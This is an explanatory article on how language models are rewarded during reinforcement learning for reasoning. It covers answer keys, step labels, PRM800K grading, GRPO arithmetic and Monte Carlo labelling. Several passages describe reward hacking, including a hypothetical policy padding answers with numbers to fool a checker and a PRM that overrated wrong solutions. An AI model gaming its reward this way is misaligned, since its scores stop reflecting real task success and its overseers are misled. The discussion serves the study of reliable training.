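# Supervision bottlenecks in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

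## How a language model is rewarded for reasoning, and what each reward costs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to make the models better at problems that take several steps of reasoning, especially in mathematics and programming. The scores, which are the supervision, can come from a person who reads the work, an answer key, a set of software tests, or a second model trained to imitate such judgments. Each of these requires money, computing or time. A supervision bottleneck arises when the supply of trustworthy scores, rather than the size of the model or the number of chips, limits how much the model can learn.

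The model being trained is called the *policy*, and one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning and final answer, is a *rollout*. In each round of training, the training program picks a task and has the policy attempt it several times. The attempts differ because a language model chooses each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) describe the repeated attempts as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about the task. Each rollout is then scored. Finally, the program changes the policy's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens of the better rollouts become more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. The next round begins with the slightly changed policy.

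### Scoring a three-line solution

Suppose the task is to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. A good rollout has three steps:

1. 3x − 6 = 2x + 5
2. x − 6 = 5
3. x = 11

An *outcome reward* depends only on the rollout's final answer. It is 1 if the answer is 11 and 0 otherwise. A *step reward*, also called a process reward, scores each line separately. A rollout that gets the first two lines right but then subtracts 6 instead of adding it, arriving at x = −1, receives an outcome reward of 0. Its step rewards are 1, 1 and 0, which show that the error is in the third line.

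Both kinds of reward depend on an *oracle function*, a procedure outside the policy whose verdict the training treats as the truth. For this equation, the oracle could be an answer key with the entry 11. It could also be a short program that needs no key and approves the proposed x if substituting it into the equation gives 27 on both sides. Software engineers use "oracle" in nearly the same sense, for the part of a test that decides whether a program's output is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, insist on separating the source of a verdict's authority from the mechanism that computes it. With an answer key, the key is the source of authority and the mechanism is the *checker*, the code that extracts "11" from the rollout and compares it with the key. The checker can make mistakes even when the key is right. Other checkers include programs that run code against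 tests, proof checkers for formal mathematics, and language models that read a response alongside a reference answer.

An exact oracle can sometimes check individual steps too. For example, a few lines of code could test whether x = 11 still satisfies each equation in the solution. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a program that can already solve the task to supply the acceptable next moves, and rewards the policy for choosing one of them. Nobody has such a program for most reasoning written in ordinary prose.

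Developers therefore often train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the verdict. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives a whole solution one score. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) lays out the standard recipe, which is to sample many solutions to questions with known answers, mark each solution right or wrong, and train the model to predict the mark. Without an answer key, an ORM might give the rollout that ends in x = −1 a score of 0.1, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores every step, and its training needs *step labels*, which mark whether each step is correct. People can write these labels, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of graded solution steps. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a way to estimate them. For example, developers can have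 a model finish the solution many times from the line x − 6 = 5, and treat that line as correct if a large share of the endings reach 11.

### When the score is wrong

A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the checker accepts. If the equation's answer key mistakenly listed −1, the rollout with the slip in its last line would earn full reward.

A *false negative* is a correct solution that the checker rejects. For example, if a rollout ends with "x = 22/2" and the checker compares it with "11" character by character, the rollout gets no reward.

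*Reward hacking* is gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. For example, if the checker only searched each rollout for the characters "11", the policy could learn to end every solution with a list of the whole numbers up to a thousand.

Whether a verdict is a false positive depends on what the reward is for. A rollout could wrongly expand the bracket to 3x + 6, reach x + 6 = 5, then add 6 instead of subtracting it and get x = 11, because the two errors cancel. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verdicts, classes accepting this answer as a false positive if the true reward should reflect valid reasoning. If only the answer matters, the verdict is correct.

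Even a checker with a low error rate can reward many wrong solutions when the task is hard. Suppose the policy solves a task in 1% of its rollouts, and the checker accepts every right solution but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, about 10 are right, and the checker also accepts about 10 of the 990 wrong ones, so about half of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. Hacking is worse than these accidental errors because training reinforces whatever earns reward, so the policy learns to repeat any false positive it can reproduce. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) defines hacking as a policy raising the reward it trains on while the true objective falls.

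Arunkumar and colleagues also call the checker in mathematics and code exact, which is fair when it compares two integers but overstates its reliability when an answer can be written in many forms. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dealt with this problem by rewriting questions so that every answer was an integer. When an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c.

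### From scores to updates

A raw reward of 1 carries little information by itself. On an easy task nearly every rollout earns it; on a hard one it marks a rare success. Training methods therefore work with an *advantage*, a measure of how much better a rollout did than expected. The method that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeek researchers set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It takes the expectation from the group of rollouts on the same task, and so avoids the second large model that the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, typically trains to predict the score. For a rollout with reward r, the advantage is

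A = (r − mean) / std

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards in the group.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses groups of 16 rollouts. If 4 of the 16 rollouts on the equation are right, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right rollout then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. These values sum to zero across the group. Software that divides by 15 instead of 16 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.68 and −0.56. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as DAPO does, gives the same values, because normalization removes the shift and scale of the rewards.

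*SPPO* (2026) derives that when a fraction p̂ of the rollouts in a group are correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and each incorrect one gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Training therefore reinforces a correct rollout more strongly when correct rollouts are rarer in the group. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, it gets +3.87, while each of the 15 incorrect ones gets −0.26.

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. In the rollout that made an error in its last line, this lowers the probability of the two correct lines along with the wrong one. Much of this effect cancels out over many rollouts, because the same correct lines also begin the successful solutions. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and its original form subtracts a penalty when the policy drifts from a reference copy.

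Step rewards penalize errors more precisely. DeepSeekMath describes a version of GRPO that normalizes the step scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onward. In a group of two rollouts, the correct one and the one with the slip, outcome rewards give every token of the first +1 and every token of the second −1. With step rewards, the five correct steps each normalize to +0.45 and the wrong one to −2.24, so the tokens in the faulty rollout's three lines get −1.34, −1.79 and −2.24. The penalty grows toward the error, although the correct opening line is still penalized, and the group needs six correctness judgments instead of two.

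### Groups that teach nothing

If all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no update. Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, because the standard deviation is also zero. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, when k of G rollouts are right, the size of the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the contrast between the right rollouts and the wrong ones. For 16 rollouts, the square-root factor is 0.50 when eight are right, 0.43 when four are right, 0.24 when one is right and zero when none are.

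How often this happens depends on the *solve rate* p, the share of the policy's rollouts on the task that succeed. If rollouts succeed independently, all G pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a solve rate of 1% with 16 rollouts, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99^16, or about 0.85, so about 85% of the groups provide no training signal.

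| Solve rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (or 99%) | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% (or 95%) | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 25% (or 75%) | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A trainer can respond by sampling more. DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both outcomes. If every task had a 1% solve rate, this would take nearly seven groups, or about 108 rollouts, for each usable group. Larger groups also help, but harder tasks need more rollouts per group. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task the policy solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to deliver 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a task it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

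GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of rollouts that are all wrong because it compares rollouts only with each other. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring each right rollout +1 and each wrong one −1, regardless of the other rollouts in the group, so that an all-wrong group still pushes the policy away from what it tried. Changing the scoring rule cannot add a correct solution to such a group, however.

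### What the scores cost

The first cost is fixed per task, however many rollouts follow. Someone has to write the equation and work out the answer, or write the programming problem and its tests, and make sure that both are right.

Step labels add work for every step, so longer solutions take more work to label. Human graders spend expert time on each step, while sampled endings require computing. Sampling eight continuations from each line of the three-line solution means generating 24 extra continuations to label a single rollout.

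Scoring each rollout also takes computation, on top of what it takes to generate the rollout. Comparing two integers takes almost none, but running a large test suite or having a language model read a long answer can take much more.

A hypothetical training run with 10,000 tasks and 16 rollouts per task produces 160,000 rollouts in one pass. If human graders spent a minute on each rollout, they would need about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Grading each step instead, at ten steps per solution and a minute per step, would take one person over 13 years. Preparing 10,000 answer keys at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, and reusing them for a second pass would add no human time.

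Training also takes time, which extra money can reduce only up to a point. In the basic loop, each round needs the policy that the previous round produced, so rounds can't run in parallel. If the verdicts for each round take an hour to arrive, 1,000 rounds take about six weeks. Adding graders or machines can shorten the hour, but not below the time that the slowest single verdict needs. Generation has the same problem: the DAPO paper points out that when a system waits for the whole batch, the longest rollouts largely determine how long generation takes.

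Developers can trade human work for computation by training a reward model on one round of human labels, then using it in place of the human grader. But those labels describe rollouts from an earlier policy, and the policy keeps changing. DeepSeekMath therefore retrains the reward model during the run on fresh rollouts mixed with 10% of older data, which means repeating part of the initial work.

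*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer key or a task-specific test suite as human supervision of that task, even when a program does all the scoring. For example, the answer key for 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 can be used to score a million rollouts on that equation, but a different equation needs its own key. In expert fields, new answers and tests are expensive to produce.

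A task also becomes less useful as the policy improves. At a 99% solve rate, a group of 16 gives no training signal 85% of the time, as often as it did at 1%. Training then needs harder tasks, whose answers usually take more skill to write and check. The substitution program needs no answer keys, since it can check any equation of this kind, and a second program could generate such equations without end. But once the policy solves 99% of them, adding more equations of the same difficulty would not reduce the share of groups that give no signal.

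## Paying people to grade every step: PRM800K

The most direct way to get step labels is to pay people to read solutions line by line. DeepMind did this for mathematics in 2022 and kept about 10,000 labels. OpenAI followed in 2023 with more than a million, which it published as PRM800K. The two teams reached different conclusions on whether step labels help a model get more answers right.

### Ten thousand labels on grade-school problems

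In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured two error rates on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with integer answers. The final-answer error is the share of test problems on which the model gives the wrong number. The reasoning error is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly calculated that a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings uses 12 masks in two days, but it wrote in one step that "there are 2 days in a day".

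The DeepMind model, which has 70 billion weights, learned either by imitation or by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Imitation supervises every step, because the model copies the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. In expert iteration, the model writes 96 solutions to each problem and trains to imitate the ones a filter keeps. The filter can be an answer key or the score of an outcome reward model (ORM). With a process reward model (PRM), the model instead proposes 96 candidates for each next step and keeps the one the PRM scores highest.

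To label training data for the PRM, human annotators read each problem, its reference solution and the model's attempt, then marked the attempt's first major mistake. A major mistake is a step that is false or that puts the right answer out of reach unless the solver undoes it. Every step before the mistake counts as correct, and the mistake and all later steps count as incorrect, so one mark labels the whole solution. Because the budget was limited, the team annotated only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, with three solutions for each.

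Good graders were hard to find. Of 91 candidates, 21 joined the pool after passing a test that required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The team then assigned two graders to each problem in a fifth of the set, and threw out all the work of four graders who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. Those four had produced 21% of the data. After cleaning, 1,560 solutions to 530 problems remained, with 9,856 step labels, or about six per solution.

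Measuring the reasoning error took another 4,000 readings. For each of ten versions of the model, 200 solutions with correct final answers were each graded by two people. The table gives the main results. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
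|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, filtered by answer key | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Practice, filtered by answer key | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Practice, filtered by ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then practice filtered by ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
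| Imitation, then practice filtered by PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of supervision made little difference to final answers but mattered more for the reasoning. The model reached 23.5% error when trained with an answer key and 22.3% when trained to imitate full solutions. When only the answer key filtered the model's practice solutions, 12.4% of its right answers still relied on a wrong step, even with an ORM choosing the solution. Using an ORM as the filter cut this to 5.5%, and the best models trained to imitate written solutions got below 4%.

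The ORM's success is surprising because its training included no judgments of individual steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its step-by-step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model to learn than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may hold only in domains like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

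So the human step labels added very little here beyond what an answer key and an ORM could supply. The reasoning error rates are also noisy. The 12.4% figure averages two graders, and it would be 2.1% if only mistakes marked by both counted, or 22.8% if one grader's mark were enough.

### A production line for a million labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran the comparison at OpenAI with far more grading. They used MATH, a dataset of problems much harder than those in GSM8K, and a version of GPT-4 that wrote one step per line. Labelers gave each step one of three labels:

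- *Positive*: the step is correct, reasonable and makes progress toward the solution.
- *Neutral*: the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress.
- *Negative*: anything else.

The neutral label let the team put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. The decision made little difference. The finished reward model chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad. Labelers saw the final answer, which helped them catch their own misunderstandings. Unlike DeepMind's annotators, they did not see a reference solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them toward one way of solving the problem.

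In the first phase, labelers judged several alternative continuations at every step and could write their own when all of them were bad. This went poorly because many alternatives repeated one another, and some solutions were long strings of reasonable remarks that made no progress. The phase produced only about 40,000 labels, 5% of the dataset.

In the second phase, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance and had labelers stop at the first negative step. This saves labour and makes the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. Both methods then indicate that every step of a correct solution is right and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the mistake's location.

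The second phase ran in ten rounds. In each, the model generated many solutions per problem, the latest PRM ranked them, and labelers received the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these solutions contains at least one mistake that the PRM did not detect, so grading it should improve the PRM more than grading a solution with an obvious mistake. OpenAI retrained the PRM on all the new labels between rounds. Because of this selection, only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in a right answer, although 73% of the graded steps are correct.

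Before joining the second phase, each labeler graded 30 questions for which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called wrong. OpenAI admitted those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. It then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round, removed labelers whose work got worse, and turned common mistakes into teaching material.

OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, or 10.7 labels per solution. Training used about 800,000 of them, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The other 26% of the labels were for quality control or belonged to steps that the labeler could not finish grading. The 12,000 problems included 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 test problems for evaluation.

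Lightman and colleagues did not report the labels' cost, the labelers' wages or the time the work took. As an illustration, if each label took half a minute and labelers earned $25 an hour, the labeling would have taken about 9,000 hours and cost about $226,000. At two minutes per label and $50 an hour, it would have taken about 36,000 hours and cost about $1.8 million.

### What the labels bought

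OpenAI tested its reward models by best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its step scores, which estimates the chance that every step is right. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM chose a correct answer on 78.2% of the 500 MATH problems. It beat both an ORM and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM chose a correct answer on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote.

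This comparison is not quite fair to either model. The ORM trained on ten times as many solutions, which could be graded automatically against an answer key, while the PRM trained on solutions chosen to be difficult. Repeating the experiment under equal conditions with human graders would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human graders to label training data for much smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute. When the solutions were identical and only the kind of label varied, step labels gave better results at every dataset size they tried, from one to 200 solutions per problem.

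OpenAI used the same stand-in grader to estimate how much careful selection helps. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong-answer ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Judging by the slopes of the fitted lines, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as picking solutions at random. If the ratio held for human graders, OpenAI would have needed about 2.1 million labels to get the same benefit from random solutions.

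The team did not measure this gain with human labels. When it also retrained the small selecting model between rounds, as it had in the real data collection, the training became unstable and the results were no better. So the evidence supports choosing convincing wrong solutions, but not the ten rounds of retraining.

This kind of selection also needs an answer key, to tell which solutions are wrong. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead select solutions by the reward model's uncertainty. Their PRM has several output heads that each score every step, and a solution goes to the grader only if the heads' predictions are uncertain or differ somewhere up to the first predicted mistake. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched the performance of training on the full pool while using half the labels. The grader was another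 language model rather than a person, because they consider human step labels prohibitively expensive.

The larger gap in the PRM800K results is that OpenAI never used the PRM's scores to train the policy with reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues call this a natural next step that they deliberately left out. The 78.2% shows how well the PRM chooses among solutions from a fixed policy. Training on its scores would invite reward hacking, because the PRM overrated some solutions. In one problem, two people swap balls between bags holding balls of five colours, and the PRM accepted a solution that counted 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10.

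The PRM's behavior under heavy selection is somewhat reassuring. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy held steady as the number of solutions grew, while the ORM's slipped slightly because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that it scores highly. But picking from 1,860 solutions is a much weaker test than thousands of rounds of training. DeepMind trained a policy on PRM scores, with far fewer labels, and it performed about as well as the one trained on ORM scores.

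### Why the two studies disagree

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from DeepMind's result to the amount of grading. In their small-scale experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels became clear only as the datasets grew. DeepMind had 9,856 labels, and OpenAI used about 80 times as many. Model strength seems to matter less, since OpenAI's small models also benefited from step labels.

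This explanation fits the numbers, but neither team tested it on grade-school problems with a large set of labels. The choice of dataset may also explain part of the difference. On GSM8K, the ORM had already come to resemble a PRM, so human labels had little to add. On MATH, outcome labels from the large PRM, which rejects a right answer with bad reasoning, worked noticeably better than labels from an answer key, so right answers reached by luck were evidently making the answer-key labels less useful.

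The two papers also disagree about which method needed less supervision in the 2022 experiment. Lightman and colleagues write that DeepMind's process supervision reached the same final-answer error with less data. Uesato and colleagues report that outcome supervision needed less labelling, because an answer takes one to four tokens per question and a written solution takes hundreds. Their account is more reliable because they ran the experiment. The confusion may come from counting solutions, since the PRM trained on 1,560 and the ORM on roughly 680,000 (96 per problem). But a program graded the ORM's solutions against the answer key, and the PRM started from the ORM's weights.

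### Longer solutions, harder subjects

The graded solutions averaged about six labels each on GSM8K and almost eleven on MATH. Stopping at the first mistake saves graders less work as the policy improves, because they read more steps before finding one, on average ten if one step in ten is wrong and fifty if one in fifty is. Later steps can also take longer to judge because they depend on more earlier steps.

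Grading only up to the first mistake may not work for newer models, which often correct their own mistakes. For this reason, *VisualPRM* (2025), which introduced a reward model for problems with images, had experts grade every step of the solutions in its test set.

When a model uses tools such as search engines and calculators, the grader may have to correct its steps as well as grade them. In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), the model proposed one step at a time, and the annotator rewrote any wrong step before the model continued, so the model and the annotator had to wait for each other. This produced 1,731 step labels on 485 tasks, all of which the authors and three trusted annotators then reviewed again. DeepMind had also asked its annotators for corrections at first, but stopped because it could not specify the job precisely enough.

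Labeling time rises much faster with difficulty than with length. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected step labels on 200 solutions that leading 2025 models wrote for olympiad problems. The solutions average 9.3 steps, fewer than in PRM800K, yet labeling them took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or 16 minutes per step and two and a half hours per solution. At that pace, the million labels of PRM800K would have taken one person about 146 years of full-time work.

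These steps are slow to grade for several reasons. Most of the annotators had an advanced degree in mathematics, and few people can do the job. More than three quarters of the questions are open-ended, and many require a proof, so there is often no short answer to check the result against. A step passes only if every lemma it relies on is stated and applied correctly, and any step that builds on an earlier mistake also fails.

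Reward models trained on easier material grade harder problems poorly. A 72-billion-parameter PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on an older benchmark but 37.3 on the olympiad solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that weak graders tend to mark nearly every step as correct. Harder subjects therefore need new labels from more expensive annotators, which is one reason other teams began estimating step labels automatically.

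### How far graders agree

More grading helps only if the grades are consistent. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. DeepMind's graders agreed 87% of the time on whether a solution with the right answer was free of mistakes, but their kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were fine, so two people who mostly answered "fine" would have agreed about 80% of the time without reading carefully.

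On the first wrong step in the training data, the same study measured a kappa of 0.915. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team had already used the same problems to remove the least consistent annotators. The contrast still makes sense, because a solution with a wrong answer usually has a clear point where it goes wrong, while a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer can be subtle or debatable. In one case, an annotator marked a solution as wrong because of a blank line. Such ambiguity is a problem because step labels are needed to catch bad reasoning behind right answers, which an answer key cannot detect.

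OpenAI published no comparable figure for PRM800K. Labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of an entry test, but that threshold doesn't measure how often labelers agreed with each other.

Later studies in other fields found moderate to good agreement. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set for medical reasoning, two physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, slightly less than DeepMind's 87%. The kappa is higher, at 0.69, because right and wrong steps were more evenly balanced. Both physicians were reviewing mistakes that a program had already marked, which may have raised their agreement.

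Clearer instructions can help graders agree. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three annotators judged whether whole responses, including their reasoning, were correct. All three agreed in 61% of cases at first and in 75% after the researchers improved the instructions. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and logical reasoning, three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, after a competency test and training for the science graders. The researchers still discarded about 15% of the data. Using three graders roughly triples the cost of each label.

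Agreement between graders depends heavily on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) studied a system that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and web-style searches of Wikipedia. Two language models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, labeled 500 samples using the same written rules. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and 0.12, barely better than chance, on intermediate reasoning steps.

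These numbers compare two models, so they don't directly measure how well two people would agree. In a separate check, the researchers graded 50 of the system's attempts and matched QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps, but they didn't report a kappa. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the comparison between the models. The rules are probably part of the problem, because they required reasoning steps to be useful as well as correct, and two careful graders can agree that a sentence is true but disagree about whether it helped. A reasoning step had to extract useful information or identify a specific gap in what the system knew, and the default grade was "bad".

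## Estimating step labels by sampling: Math-Shepherd and its successors

Developers can estimate a step's label by sampling endings from that step instead of paying people to grade it. Researchers call these estimates *Monte Carlo labels*. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on such labels without any human grading of steps. They then used its scores to train a policy with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not done with PRM800K.

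### From continuations to labels

The procedure starts from a problem with a known answer and a solution that some model has written.

1. Cut the solution after each step.
2. From each cut, have a model called the *completer* write N = 8 continuations, each ending in an answer.
3. Compare the eight answers with the known one.
4. Convert the comparisons into a label for the step before the cut.

If a₁ to a_N are the answers the continuations reach and a* is the known answer, the two kinds of label are

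hard label = 1 if a_j = a* for at least one j, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of j for which a_j = a*) / N

A faulty solution to 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 might reach x − 6 = 5 but then give x = −1. If seven of eight continuations from x − 6 = 5 reach the correct answer, 11, that line gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.875. If no continuation from x = −1 reaches 11, both labels for the last line are 0, which identifies it as the mistake.

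Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of several models and removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They used Llemma-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, as the completer. They found that soft labels made no real difference to the PRM, so they trained it on hard labels for convenience.

Math-Shepherd checked its labels against 160 GSM8K steps graded by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, compared with about 75% for earlier automatic methods that matched each step against a reference solution. When the completer's training data excluded the tested questions, its estimates differed much more from the human labels. This matters for scaling because the method seems to work best on problems the completer has already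 been trained on.

### What the policy gained

Training with the PRM's step scores as rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The training used Proximal Policy Optimization and gave a reward at the end of each step.

Most of that gain came without step labels. With an ORM, whose training data requires an answer key but no continuations, the same algorithm reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. Step labels added another 2.3 and 1.7 points, respectively.

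The PRM also lost its advantage over majority voting once it had been used to train the policy. Choosing among 256 solutions per problem from the original policy, the PRM picked a correct answer on 37.3% of a 500-problem MATH test, against 35.1% for majority voting. With solutions from the trained policy, the figures were 41.1% and 42.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy, and suggested repeating the cycle. They did not try this, and each repetition would require sampling new continuations.

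### Counting the continuations

Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, put the average Math-Shepherd solution at six or seven steps. At eight continuations per step, labelling all 440,000 solutions would have taken between 21 and 25 million continuations.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. Like the graders in PRM800K's second phase, OmegaPRM only needs to find the first mistake, so it uses binary search over the ordered steps.

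OmegaPRM uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. Suppose the solution has eight steps, the first error is in step 7, and each check samples eight continuations. The first check is after step 4. If a quarter of the continuations reach the correct answer, OmegaPRM assumes that steps 1 to 4 are fine and searches the second half. After step 6, half succeed, so the error comes later. After step 7, none do, so step 7 is the first error. The three checks use 24 continuations, compared with 64 for checking every step. In general, a solution of M steps with k continuations per check needs about k × log₂ M continuations instead of k × M.

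The saving is smaller in practice, because a search that goes through the steps in order can also stop at the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared the two searches on the same 800 wrong solutions. Going in order took 5.3 checks per solution and binary search took 3.3, which reduced the number of continuations by 36%. The paper's own method reduced it by 66%, almost entirely by varying the number of continuations per check. It started with 16 and stopped once ten had succeeded or the total reached 72, while the other two searches always drew 48.

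OmegaPRM saves more computation by reusing the solutions it has sampled. Each check produces complete solutions, some right and some wrong. If a prefix (the opening steps of a solution) sometimes leads to the right answer, the first error in any wrong solution that continues from it presumably comes after the prefix. The next search can start there without checking the prefix again. The algorithm stores these results in a tree, with the question at the root and a branch wherever continuations diverge.

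To decide which failed continuation to search next, it computes

Q = 0.5^(1 − MC) × 0.9^(length / 500)

where MC is the share of continuations from the prefix that succeed and length is the number of tokens in the failed one. A 500-token failure scores 0.83 if seven of eight continuations from its prefix succeeded, and 0.49 if only one did. The algorithm therefore favours mistakes that the model usually avoids, much as OpenAI sent its labelers convincing wrong answers. A separate bonus steers it toward prefixes it has seldom visited.

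OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels with the same compute that produced 200,000 by the step-by-step method, 75 times as many. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of them. Binary search accounts for perhaps a factor of four, since they cut each solution into about 16 pieces, and the rest must come mainly from reuse. But labels that share a question and its opening steps overlap heavily, so the 15 million probably contain much less than 75 times the information.

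In the main result, the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. A plain majority vote over 64 solutions reached 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K added 0.4 points.

Sampling is clearly cheaper than grading. Sun and colleagues labelled 50,000 steps in about 260 hours on four A100 chips, or about 75 seconds of chip time per label. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, a label costs about 4 cents, compared with 21 cents under the lower of the two illustrative estimates for PRM800K.

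### Why the labels are biased

Both formulas measure how likely the completer is to reach the answer from a given step. This likelihood can be high for an incorrect step or low for a correct one.

A wrong step can still lead to the right answer, because models sometimes notice and repair mistakes. A continuation from x = −1 might substitute −1 into the equation, get −9 on one side and 3 on the other, and redo the last line. Sun and colleagues show a real case in which the completer recovered from an obvious error in step 6. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the hard label passes the step with probability

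1 − (1 − p)^8

For a wrong step from which 20% of continuations recover, this is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83%.

Conversely, the rule can mark a correct step on a hard problem as wrong. If the completer finishes correctly only 5% of the time, the probability that all eight continuations fail, and that the step is therefore marked wrong, is 0.95^8, or about 66%.

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Step passes with 4 | With 8 | With 16 | With 64 |
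|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Sampling more continuations from each step does not solve the problem, because it makes both right and wrong steps more likely to be labeled correct. On GSM8K, where the completer was strong, Math-Shepherd's hard labels became less accurate beyond four continuations per step, which the paper attributes to false positives.

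A stricter rule fails too. If a step needs two successes out of eight to pass, the wrong step in this example passes half the time and the right one 6% of the time. Soft labels avoid the cutoff but still rank the wrong step higher, at about 0.20 compared with about 0.05 for the right one.

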